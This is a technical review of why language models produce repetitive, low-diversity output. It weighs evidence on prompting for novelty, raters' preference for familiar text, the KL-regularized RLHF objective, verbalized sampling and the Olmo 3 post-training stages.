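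The researchers wrote 25 prompts. Two controls asked only for many creative solutions. Most of the others followed established methods such as brainstorming or TRIZ, a system for solving engineering problems. Four were written for language models, and one of these just told the model to "go beyond obvious answers" and include "wild, futuristic, or playful directions". The five models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B.

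*Novelty* in this study is the distance, from 0 to 1, between an idea and the nearest idea that the control prompts produced for the plain version of the task.

| | Ideas per list | Average novelty | Novelty of the five most novel ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control prompts | 24.2 and 19.2 | 0.468 and 0.474 | 0.586 and 0.571 |
| Best brainstorming prompt | 30.3 | 0.498 | 0.616 |
| Best prompt written for models | 23.6 | 0.525 | 0.633 |
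| Best TRIZ prompt | 9.3 | 0.542 | 0.597 |

The gains were modest, and elaborate methods had no consistent advantage over short requests for unusual ideas. The best TRIZ prompt had the highest average novelty, but its five most novel ideas barely beat those of the controls. It produced fewer than half as many ideas as they did, so its top five came from a smaller pool. Carichon and colleagues' tests found little or no significant improvement in novelty for several methods, including design thinking, although they state at one point that every method beat the controls.

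Part of the gain may also come from how novelty was measured. One task version in seven is the plain version that supplied the reference ideas. On those versions, the control prompts' ideas are compared with ideas from the same prompts, which should make them look less novel. If the controls scored half as high there as on the other versions, their average would fall by almost 0.04, while the gain for the best prompt written for models is only about 0.05.

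A similar problem affects the finding that surprising adjectives make ideas more novel. The reference ideas answer the task without the adjective, so changing the task should raise measured novelty even if the model is no more inventive.

Carichon and colleagues also report that models were less original on eleven well-known creativity tasks, such as finding uses for a brick. They suspect that the models repeat solutions from their training data. But they compared plain versions of these tasks with an average that included versions with the added adjectives, and this mismatch could produce the difference even if training data had no influence.

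They conclude more broadly that prompts can make individual ideas more unusual while the models stay within a shared, restricted set of ideas. The models' most frequent keywords overlapped, and their solutions relied heavily on digital technology. Deng and colleagues also saw many smart devices and apps. But it is hard to tell how restricted the set is without people's solutions to the same tasks, since someone asked in the 2020s to improve online train tickets will probably think of digital technology too.

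Schaeffer and colleagues show how much the answer depends on the measure. They asked 15 models for metaphors on twelve topics, using a plain request and five rewordings. In one rewording, they told the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, and in another, to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose. They measured variety in the embeddings with *effective rank*, which, like the Vendi score, is the exponential of the entropy of eigenvalues. The poet prompt raised the effective rank from 44 to 120.

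The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and the change was not statistically significant. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. But that model could not classify 39% to 45% of the answers to the strongest rewordings, compared with 20% before, so it may have missed some new ideas. The results suggest that asking for unusual metaphors changes the language a lot and the underlying ideas somewhat.

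Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, but much of the repetition remained. They argue that the solution should include changes to training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about other remedies, and the persona experiments support their point. If a prompt can bring out different ideas, post-training cannot have removed them completely, though it may have made them rare. Verbalized sampling, which asks for several answers with a probability for each, is another such prompt.

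### More ideas or a better best idea?

Repetition makes a list of ideas less likely to include an excellent one. Suppose each distinct idea has a 10% chance of being excellent, independently of the others. Ten different ideas then have a 65% chance of including an excellent one. If eight of the ten are the same, the list has only three distinct ideas, and the chance falls to 27%.

Now suppose that a prompt for wild ideas produces ten different ones, but each has only a 3% chance of being excellent. The chance of getting at least one excellent idea is 26%, so the extra variety hasn't helped. The user also has more bad ideas to read and may not recognize the good one. Whether variety helps therefore depends on how much it lowers the quality of each idea.

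*IDEAFix* cannot settle this, because nobody rated the usefulness of its ideas. Its "top five" are the most novel ideas, and they could all be useless. Deng and colleagues measured only variety and leave open how variety relates to usefulness.

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures variety only among answers that meet a minimum standard of quality, which it calls *validity*. Variety is the effective number of valid answers divided by the number of possible ones, so nonsense doesn't raise the score. In one example of repetition, GPT-5.5 kept naming Valparaíso, Chile, when asked for a random city.

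To see why more random sampling often fails, researchers examined the tokens a model could choose next. For each candidate, they let the model finish the text in its most likely way and had another model judge whether the result was acceptable. On a story-writing task, Qwen3.5-35B gave most of the probability to a few tokens. The rest formed a long tail of much less likely tokens, with acceptable and unacceptable ones mixed. A higher temperature moves probability into the whole tail, so it produces more nonsense along with more variety. A strict cutoff removes the nonsense but also many acceptable continuations.

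The losses compound as the text gets longer. If a cutoff keeps 80% of the acceptable continuations at each of ten steps, only about 11% (0.8¹⁰) of the acceptable ten-step sequences remain reachable. In experiments on up to three successive tokens, the trade-off got worse at each step, and larger models were only slightly better at ranking acceptable tokens above unacceptable ones.

This explains why temperature is a poor way to get more ideas, and why changing the prompt can work better. A persona changes which tokens are likely, so the model can start somewhere new without sampling unlikely tokens. But Banayeeanzade and colleagues treat all valid answers as equally good, even dull stories, so their measure cannot show whether the best story in a varied set is better than the best in a repetitive one.

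## Raters' preference for familiar text

Language models may keep returning to the same metaphors and product ideas because the people who rate their answers like familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that this typicality bias is a pervasive cause of diversity collapse. They cite psychological research suggesting that people like what they have seen often and judge easily read text to be truer and better. Their argument concerns requests with many equally good answers, but the formulas behind it also show when such a bias would hide a correct answer, which is a more serious failure.

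### From a mild preference to a dominant answer

Zhang and colleagues begin with the reward that training assigns to an answer *y* to a prompt *x*:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

- r_true is how good the answer really is.
- π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives to the answer. It stands in for familiarity, since text prediction makes typical text likely.
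- α is the strength of the typicality bias. At α = 0, raters care only about quality.
- ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. It is the same for every answer, so it has no effect on which answer wins.

The reward follows the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. If one answer's reward is higher by *d*, a rater prefers it with probability 1/(1 + e^−*d*). This probability is 50% for no difference, 73% for a difference of 1 and 95% for a difference of 3.

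RLHF then looks for the model π that maximizes

average reward − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence measures how far the model has drifted from the starting model. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over π's answers, and it is zero if the two models are identical. A larger β increases the penalty for drifting.

This problem has an exact solution, π*, found by multiplying each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that the objective equals a constant minus β KL(π ‖ π*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions match, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

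Putting the biased reward into the solution gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, and raising unequal probabilities to such a power increases the ratios between them. Suppose three equally good answers have starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If α equals β, then γ = 2, and squaring the probabilities gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing these by their sum, 0.46, gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

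| | Starting model | γ = 2 | γ = 6.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most familiar answer | 60% | 78% | 99% |
| Second answer | 30% | 20% | 1% |
| Least familiar answer | 10% | 2% | 0.0006% |

The last column uses β = 0.1 and α = 0.57, one of Zhang and colleagues' estimates from real ratings.

### The evidence from ratings

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which each answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The answer that was more predictable under a base model, measured by average log-probability per token, tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07.

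The appendix of *Verbalized Sampling* restates this effect as odds. An advantage of one standard deviation in predictability multiplied the odds of the higher helpfulness rating by 1.42 to 1.47, which turns an even choice into roughly 59% to 41%. A second fit, which used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, gave a slightly lower α, between 0.46 and 0.49.

The association is clear, but part of it may reflect raters' good judgment. Of two equally correct answers, one can be clumsy or drift off topic. That answer will be harder to predict and also less helpful, so raters are right to mark it down.

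Length is another possible explanation. Later words in a text have more context to predict them from, so longer answers may have a higher average log-probability per token. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that people also tend to favour longer answers, although *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a modest effect. The fits for α adjust for correctness but not for length.

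*Verbalized Sampling* reports a broader check with five base models and four preference datasets. The base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 52% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence, because the pairs were not matched for quality and a base model may well give good answers higher probability than bad ones. GPT-4 supplied the judgments in one of the datasets, so its figures don't measure human preferences. In the dataset of human judgments on summaries, the figures were only 52% to 56%, and the lowest could be due to chance.

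Some of the bias may come from the reward model rather than the raters. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had ten reward models score single words as answers to short questions. Common words got higher scores than rare ones in all ten models when the question asked for the best thing, and in seven when it asked for the worst. The paper suggests this is because developers build reward models from base models, which already favour common words.

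*RewardBench 2* (2025) found a related pattern in reward models, which ranked text from their own base model higher than other reward models did, even after accounting for their training data. If reward models inherit a preference for familiar text from their base models, recruiting more careful raters would not remove it.

### Can a value per token be used for whole answers?

The formula for π* uses the log-probability of a whole answer, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token. For an answer of 100 tokens, the sum is 100 times the average, so the α for the sum and the α for the average differ by a factor of 100.

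Applying 0.57 to whole answers greatly overstates raters' preference for typical text. The reported odds imply that one standard deviation in the HelpSteer test was about 0.62 per token. If two 100-token answers differ by that much per token, the total gap is 62. Multiplying this by 0.57 gives a reward difference of 35, which means raters would practically always choose the more typical answer. The real ratings correspond to a split of about 59% to 41%.

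If raters respond to average predictability per token, the right weight for two answers of equal length is α divided by the number of tokens, or 0.0057 for 100 tokens. With β = 0.1, γ is then 1.06, and the three equally good answers end up with probabilities of 61%, 29% and 9%, almost where they started. With β = 0.01, γ is 1.57 and they end up at 72%, 24% and 4%. If the answers differ in length, the final probabilities are no longer a simple power of the starting ones.

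So the HelpSteer result supports a γ above 1, but not a large γ for answers of ordinary length. Whether typicality bias explains much of the repetition in stories or product ideas depends on how strongly the KL penalty keeps the model close to its reference model. The test is also weak evidence about one-word answers, because a weight estimated from full replies may not apply to them.

### When the bias hides a correct answer

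Now suppose that one answer is familiar and wrong, and another is unusual and correct. Let *L* be the gap between their log-probabilities in the starting model, log π_ref(familiar) − log π_ref(correct). Let *G* be the gap in true reward, r_true(correct) − r_true(familiar). According to the formula for π*, the log-odds of the familiar answer over the correct one after training are

(1 + α/β)*L* − *G*/β.

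The familiar answer remains more likely if this is positive. Multiplying by β turns the condition into

(α + β)*L* > *G*.

The term β*L* is the effect of the starting model, which the KL penalty preserves, and α*L* is the effect of the raters' bias. If the starting model is 20 times as likely to give the familiar answer as the correct one, *L* is log 20, or about 3.0. With β = 0.1 and no bias, the correct answer becomes the more likely one if its true advantage is more than 0.30. With the same β and α = 0.57, it needs an advantage of more than 2.0.

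| True advantage of the correct answer | Unbiased raters who would choose it | More likely answer after training, α = 0 | More likely answer after training, α = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equally good) | 50% | Familiar, 20 to 1 | Familiar, 500 million to 1 |
| 0.2 | 55% | Familiar, 2.7 to 1 | Familiar, 70 million to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | Correct, 1,100 to 1 | Familiar, 24,000 to 1 |
| 3 | 95% | Correct, 500 billion to 1 | Correct, 20,000 to 1 |

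In the top row, the bias only breaks a tie. The output becomes extremely repetitive, but the user still gets an answer as good as the one that disappeared. In the row for an advantage of 1, the bias does harm, because training without it would have made the correct answer dominant. This happens whenever the advantage is between 0.30 and 2.0, meaning that 57% to 88% of unbiased raters would choose the correct answer. The exact odds assume that training reaches the optimum, and real training may stop well short of it.

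The condition can also be stated as the share of raters who choose the correct answer. At a true advantage of 2.0, the bias subtracts 1.7, and the remaining 0.3 corresponds to 57% of raters choosing the correct answer. So the correct answer wins if more than about 57% of raters choose it, however biased they are. Typicality bias can therefore hide a correct answer only if it brings raters close to an even split or makes most of them choose the wrong answer.

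In Rapidata's poll on the car wash question, 71.5% of people chose driving. If raters chose the reply that recommends driving equally often, training with β = 0.1 would turn starting odds of 20 to 1 for walking into about 500 to 1 for driving. Raters who compare two well-written replies may do worse than people who choose between two buttons.

The table also applies the 0.57 weight to a whole answer, which is doubtful for anything longer than a word. A reply that recommends driving can be written in ordinary language, and might differ from one that recommends walking by a single surprising word. A gap of 3.0 spread over 100 tokens is only 0.03 per token, so a weight of 0.57 would move an even split between raters to 50.4%. The bias would then hide the correct answer only if between 57.4% and 57.9% of unbiased raters preferred it.

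For typicality bias to explain many missed answers, raters would have to favour familiar ideas, such as walking short distances, as well as familiar wording. This is plausible, since Zhang and colleagues cite research suggesting that people examine information less critically when it fits what they already believe. But their test measures only how predictable the text is, so it can't distinguish a preference for familiar ideas from a preference for familiar wording.

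### Could the training objective be the cause?

RLHF can make a model repetitive even if raters have no taste for the familiar. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare the probabilities of two answers at the optimum. After training, the odds between answers *a* and *b* are their starting odds multiplied by

exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

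A small difference in reward therefore becomes a large difference in probability. With β = 0.001, a value GX-Chen and colleagues use as an example of a weak penalty, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. They conclude that optimizing the objective correctly leads to diversity collapse, so a better optimization method would not help.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, apply the same solution to disagreement among raters. If a share *p* of raters prefers an answer, its probability after training is proportional to π_ref × *p*^(1/β). They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so training raises *p* to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that were equally likely before training, a model trained with β = 0.1 gives that answer 99.9999% of the time.

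This amplification of the majority preference can also make a model miss correct answers. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem that can be solved only with coordinates, while 60% of the preferred solutions in the training data use classical constructions. If both approaches start out equally likely and β = 0.1, the trained model tries coordinates in only 1.7% of its attempts, so ten attempts have a 16% chance of including one that uses them. If the model matched the raters' proportions and tried coordinates 40% of the time, the chance would be 99%.

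Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, splits the KL penalty into two separately weighted parts, one for staying close to the starting model and one for keeping answers varied. They report that models trained this way solved more of the difficult mathematics problems when given repeated attempts.

Amplifying the majority's preference isn't always a mistake, though. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset they used, and that much of this disagreement is probably noise. If most raters noticed a hidden constraint and a few clicked carelessly, a model should not reproduce the careless choices.

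Researchers disagree about which part of the objective reduces variety. Slocum and colleagues name the KL penalty, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the cause is maximizing average reward and that the penalty only counteracts it. The algebra favours the second view, since without a penalty the best policy is to give the highest-scoring answer every time. Slocum and colleagues' complaint is still fair in a narrower sense, because with a single β, a developer can't ask for more variety without also tying the model more closely to its starting point.

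*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the collapse to the direction in which training measures the KL divergence. The usual direction lets a model omit some good answers, while the opposite direction penalizes any omission. But if the target distribution already puts nearly all its probability on one answer, as GX-Chen and colleagues argue it often does, matching it more closely won't restore the others.

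*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a more optimistic reading of the formula, concluding that the penalty prevents collapse because the optimum gives a probability above zero to every answer the starting model could produce. This is true only in a very weak sense, since hardly any user will ever see an answer with odds of 24,000 to 1 against it.

The two explanations make different predictions about equally good answers. GX-Chen and colleagues show that if the answers' rewards are exactly equal, training leaves their relative probabilities unchanged whatever β is, so the answers at 60%, 30% and 10% would stay at those levels. Training would consistently shift probability toward the familiar answer only if the reward favored that answer, as it does under typicality bias.

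In practice, a learned reward model will rarely give two answers the same score. With β = 0.1, an arbitrary difference of 0.3 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by about 20. Such errors would also make a model repetitive, but they would sometimes favour the unusual answer. Researchers could distinguish their effect from that of raters' preference for familiar text by checking whether the answer that dominates after training is usually the one the starting model preferred.

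The effect of β is another reason to measure repetition and missed answers separately. Lowering β makes the model more repetitive, but it also reduces the starting model's influence in the condition (α + β)*L* > *G*. If most raters prefer the correct answer, the training that removes the most variety may therefore also give the correct answer its highest probability.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of good answers that are unlikely under the starting model, by just enough to make all good answers equally probable. If one answer starts out 20 times as likely as another with the same reward, and β = 0.1, the less likely one needs a bonus of 0.30. The researchers report that the method increased variety without reducing quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. But it relies on the reward model to identify good answers, so it won't boost a correct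 answer that the reward model scores as bad.

### Asking for answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which needs no further training. In their illustration, five separate requests for a coffee joke all produce the same pun about coffee getting "mugged", while a single request for five jokes with their probabilities produces five different ones. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any prompt, and that when the prompt requests a set of jokes, the most typical reply is a varied set.

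They tested the method on poems, stories and jokes with models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The scores below are 100 × (1 − average similarity between the answers' embeddings).

| | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per request | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Verbalized sampling | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as asking for one answer at a time, but only 6% to 20% higher than asking for an ordinary list. Most of the gain over single answers, from 59% for stories to 89% for jokes, came from asking for several answers at once.

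Human ratings are a better test, because embeddings also depend on wording. People rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Stories averaged 2.74 for single requests, 2.76 for lists and 3.06 for verbalized sampling. The averages were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 for poems, and 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01 for jokes. So the probabilities seem to have made poems and stories more varied but made little difference to jokes.

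The ratings covered only variety, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged quality. Zhang and colleagues report that asking for a list and using the standard form of verbalized sampling both lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. More elaborate versions, such as one where the model reasons before listing its answers, improved quality in the larger models.

The theoretical case for adding probabilities is weaker than the case for asking for several answers. *Verbalized Sampling* proves that a reply with probabilities could reproduce the starting model's distribution, but not that a trained model would give that reply. Some evidence suggests that a trained model can come close. When Claude 4 Sonnet named US states with probabilities, its probabilities, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often the names occur in a large collection of training text.

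But matching the starting model is a different goal from variety. If a user draws equally from a list of three distinct answers, the effective number of ideas is 3, but drawing from them at 60%, 30% and 10% lowers it to 2.5. The probabilities are useful for simulating a survey, where common answers should come up more often, but a novelist looking for plots may be better off ignoring them.

### Does it beat a plain list?

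*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that asks for all possible answers in one list. The measure was *diversity coverage*, which adds up the quality of all distinct answers and divides by the highest possible total. The comparison used simple questions with a fixed set of right answers, such as the countries of North America, and open-ended ones, such as a request for a funny joke.

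| Diversity coverage with 50 answers | List of all answers | The same list with probabilities | Original verbalized sampling prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions, Llama 8B | 88.6% | 89.8% | 79.2% |
| Simple questions, GPT-4o | 89.8% | 84.3% | 68.6% |
| Open-ended questions, Llama 8B | 10.0% | 9.2% | 9.1% |
| Open-ended questions, GPT-4o | 11.0% | 8.7% | 7.3% |

The plain list did best in three of the four comparisons and came within about a point of the best in the fourth. Liu and colleagues conclude that verbalized sampling does about as well as a list, or worse.

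Where the instructions are placed seems to matter more than asking for probabilities. The original verbalized sampling prompt goes into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. When Liu and colleagues put a plain list request there too, Llama scored 72.0% on the simple questions, compared with 79.2% for verbalized sampling. The two prompts scored nearly the same for GPT-4o and on the open-ended questions. The test covers only two fairly old models, and Zhang and colleagues found that larger models benefit more from their verbalized sampling method.

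Averaged over 18 models, asking for 50 answers all at once instead of one at a time roughly doubled the number of distinct answers, from 13.7 to 27.8. But the average quality score fell from 4.9 to 3.7, and answers later in a list tended to be worse. A reward model assigned these scores, so if reward models favour familiar text, the scores may be too low for some of the more unusual answers.

Prompting also doesn't restore all the variety a model could have. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) replaced some layers of post-trained models with the corresponding layers of their base models. On questions with many correct answers, this increased variety even when the prompt already used verbalized sampling, and nearly all the answers remained correct.

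These gains don't show that typicality bias caused the repetition, because asking for several different answers should help a repetitive model whether the cause is that bias, errors in the reward model, a low β or supervised fine-tuning. Verbalized sampling also doesn't solve the problem of missed answers. If a model lists both "walk" and "drive" for the car wash question and gives "walk" the higher probability, someone still has to notice that the car needs to be at the car wash.

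## One model family measured after each stage of training

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (November 2022), by a researcher writing as Janus at the company Conjecture, was one of the earliest accounts to blame RLHF for making a model repetitive. It described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 answered with much more confidence and much less variety than its base model. The title originally ended in "due to RLHF", but the post now opens with a correction because OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model.

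OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples rather than training it with reinforcement learning. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* describes this as a slightly different method that uses the same human feedback data. The correction therefore rules out reinforcement learning as the cause of this model's mode collapse, but the human ratings could still be responsible because they decided which answers the model imitated. A follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reports more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, and some cases where RLHF models were less certain of their answers than base models.

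A widely cited 2024 study by Robert Kirk and colleagues only partly supports the claim. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that RLHF made summaries less varied but made no meaningful difference to variety in instruction following.

To find out which training stage reduces the variety of a model's output, researchers need versions of the same model saved after each stage. Developers rarely release these versions, but Olmo 3's developers did for their open model family. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used them in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* to measure variety after each stage.

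### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. One is the base model, and the other 12 come from it by three routes:

- **Think** writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples with written reasoning, all from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs followed, and then RLVR.
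- **Instruct** answers directly. It starts from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. The developers trained it on another 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including three GPT models, then applied DPO with about 260,000 pairs, and then RLVR.
- **RL-Zero** skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. It has six versions, which differ in what the training rewarded (mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mix) and in how long it lasted.

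The 15 tasks range from school mathematics and news summaries to stories and contested moral questions. Each model answered every prompt 16 times. The main measure of variety is 1 minus the average similarity between the embeddings of the 16 answers, so it is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing. It averaged 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the finished Think model and 0.11 for the finished Instruct model. The Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct answers, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

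| Change in variety, in percent of the base model's | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

In the Think route, the largest fall in variety, and nearly all of the loss, came from imitating example answers through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before any preference tuning. Preference tuning did more in the Instruct route. The Instruct row gives the loss relative to the base model, but Instruct started from a Think model that had only 38% of the base model's variety left. The second round of SFT raised this to 62%, the largest recovery at any stage. DPO then lowered it to 39%, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 34%.

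The averages combine tasks with very different results. In the Instruct route, DPO removed 63% of the base model's variety on a task that involves predicting a program's output. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO added 21%, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%.

RL-Zero's 93% is not very impressive, because most of its versions had learned little, and a model that has barely changed will keep its variety. Those versions solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. The exception is a version trained for longer on code, which went from 2% to 67% on HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, while its answers there stayed as varied as the base model's.

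### Fewer errors or fewer alternatives?

Variety can fall because a model has improved. If a base model gives eight correct answers and eight different wrong ones, training that removes the wrong ones will also make its answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues call this part of the loss *quality control*. To separate it from lost variety among good answers, they took six tasks where a program can check the answers and measured variety again among only the correct ones.

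Two of these tasks are IFEval, where a reply must meet checkable conditions on its form, and MBPP, which asks for short Python programs.

| Variety | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, all answers | 0.349 | 0.196 | 0.154 |
| IFEval, correct answers | 0.333 | 0.187 | 0.155 |
| MBPP, all answers | 0.291 | 0.089 | 0.069 |
| MBPP, correct answers | 0.196 | 0.064 | 0.058 |

On IFEval, variety in Think fell by 0.153 among all answers and by 0.146 among correct ones, so about 95% of the loss remains when only correct answers are counted. On MBPP, it fell by 0.202 and 0.132, so 65% of the loss remains. For Instruct, the shares are 91% on IFEval and 62% on MBPP.

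Karouzos and colleagues give lower shares in their text, 83% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP, than these values from their table. For MBPP they may have swapped the two parts, since 38% is the share that quality control accounts for in Instruct.

The high share on IFEval makes sense, because replies can meet a requirement about their form and still say almost anything. Most of this loss of variety was therefore unnecessary for correctness. On MBPP, too, the trained models write programs that are more alike than correctness requires.

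The reported result for HumanEval is the opposite, with narrowing among correct answers making up less than 10% of the loss. But the base model solved only 14% of the 164 exercises in 16 attempts at each, so its correct answers come from at most 23 exercises. Another table in the same study lists its average accuracy as 18%, which contradicts the 14% figure because average accuracy can't exceed the share of exercises solved at least once.

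More generally, the split covers different problems for different models. A model's correct answers to a problem can be compared only if there are at least two, and a weak model manages that mainly on easy problems. The base model's figure therefore probably covers easier problems than Think's. Using only problems that both models solved at least twice would be fairer.

No program can separate good stories from bad ones. Story variety fell from 0.54 to 0.20 in both Think and Instruct, while GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, preferred their stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons. Some of the lost variety was probably just rambling, but a judge biased towards familiar writing would also favour the trained models.

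### Did the narrower models miss more answers?

Karouzos and colleagues also report pass@16, which is closer to the question of fixation than variety is.

| Solved at least once in 16 attempts | Base | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: final | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 50% | 60% | 62% | 60% | 61% | 55% | 63% |
| MBPP | 54% | 54% | 53% | 58% | 55% | 54% | 53% |
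| IFEval | 74% | 91% | 87% | 92% | 91% | 90% | 89% |
| TruthfulQA | 29% | 22% | 14% | 19% | 24% | 21% | 20% |

On seven of the eight tasks with right and wrong answers, the finished models did about as well as the base model or better, even though their answers were about two thirds less varied. On these tasks, the variety of a model's answers was a poor predictor of whether it could find a correct one.

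The exception is TruthfulQA, whose questions invite a common misconception. The base model gave an accepted answer at least once on 29% of them, while the finished Think and Instruct models did so on only 19% and 20%. In the Think route, the largest single drop came at DPO, from 22% to 14%, though reinforcement learning then recovered most of it. In the Instruct route, the drop at DPO is small enough to be chance. All six RL-Zero versions stayed between 27% and 31%.

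Of the Olmo 3 results, this one best fits the idea that preference tuning hides correct answers, but it has a serious weakness. Every model, including the base model, was right on only 7% to 12% of its first attempts, which suggests very strict marking. If the marking depended on wording, a model that varied its wording more would hit an accepted answer by luck more often, and models with less varied wording would look worse without having lost any knowledge. Checking this would require reading the base model's successful answers.

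### Switching off the written reasoning

Writing out a chain of reasoning might lead a model to the same answer every time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave the Think models an empty reasoning section, so they had to answer immediately.

Leaving out the reasoning changed variety very little on most tasks. Excluding the three summarization tasks, the finished Think model's variety averages 0.12 both with and without reasoning. But accuracy fell from 51% to 20% on geometry problems and from 93% to 75% on GSM8K. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that training has built the narrowing into the model, so leaving out the reasoning doesn't undo it.

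Contrary to the paper's statement that variety recovered on no task, it doubled on summaries of Reddit posts, from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. However, the judge preferred the model's summaries to reference summaries in only 13% of comparisons, down from 38%, so the summaries may have become more varied mostly by becoming worse.

The experiment is a rough test of what reasoning does, because forcing a model to skip a step it learned to take is an unusual condition. It also covers only one way of changing how people use a finished model. Karouzos and colleagues go further than this evidence when they write that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", but personas and revised lists got GPT-4o to cover many more kinds of product idea without further training.

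### Data, starting point or method?

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the routes to the training data. In their account, Think's outputs became much less varied during SFT because all its examples came from two models, while Instruct's broader examples left more variety for DPO to remove.

This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Think started SFT from the base model, while Instruct started from a model that had already narrowed after training on millions of examples. Instruct's recovery could come from its broader sources, the switch to answers without reasoning, or simply retraining a narrowed model on something new. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge the last possibility. A direct test would train two copies of the same base model, one on examples from two sources and the other on the same number of examples from ten.

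The sampling temperature is a smaller concern. All models ran at 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. With its recommended settings, the base model's variety was 0.37 instead of 0.32, so the shared setting makes the losses look slightly smaller than they are. But Karouzos and colleagues tried other settings only on the base model, so it is unclear how much variety a higher temperature would restore in the trained models.

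They also removed the written reasoning before comparing answers. Replies that reach the same result by different methods can then look alike, so Think may try more approaches than its score reflects.

The most important limitation for the claim about preference tuning is that the preferences didn't come directly from human raters. The pairs for Think came from Delta Learning, which pairs an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model. Instruct added pairs judged by GPT models. Instruct's 23% loss at DPO therefore can't be evidence of typicality bias in human raters, though the GPT judges may have learned human preferences from their own training. If anything, the loss suggests that preference tuning can narrow a model without human raters, as one would expect if the training objective itself amplifies small differences in reward.

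### Fine-tuning can also restore variety

If supervised fine-tuning copies the variety of its examples, it should be able to increase the variety of a model's answers as well as reduce it. Skobelev and colleagues tested this with data from many people. They measured repetition by the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. For answers with probabilities *p*ᵢ, it is the sum of *p*ᵢ².

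Suppose people split 50%, 30% and 20% over three answers to a survey question. Two people picked at random give the same answer with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. If a model gives those answers 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, two of its answers match with probability 0.665. The ratio of the model's probability to the people's is 1.75, so the model is too repetitive. A model that chose evenly among the three answers would have a ratio of 0.88 and be too varied.

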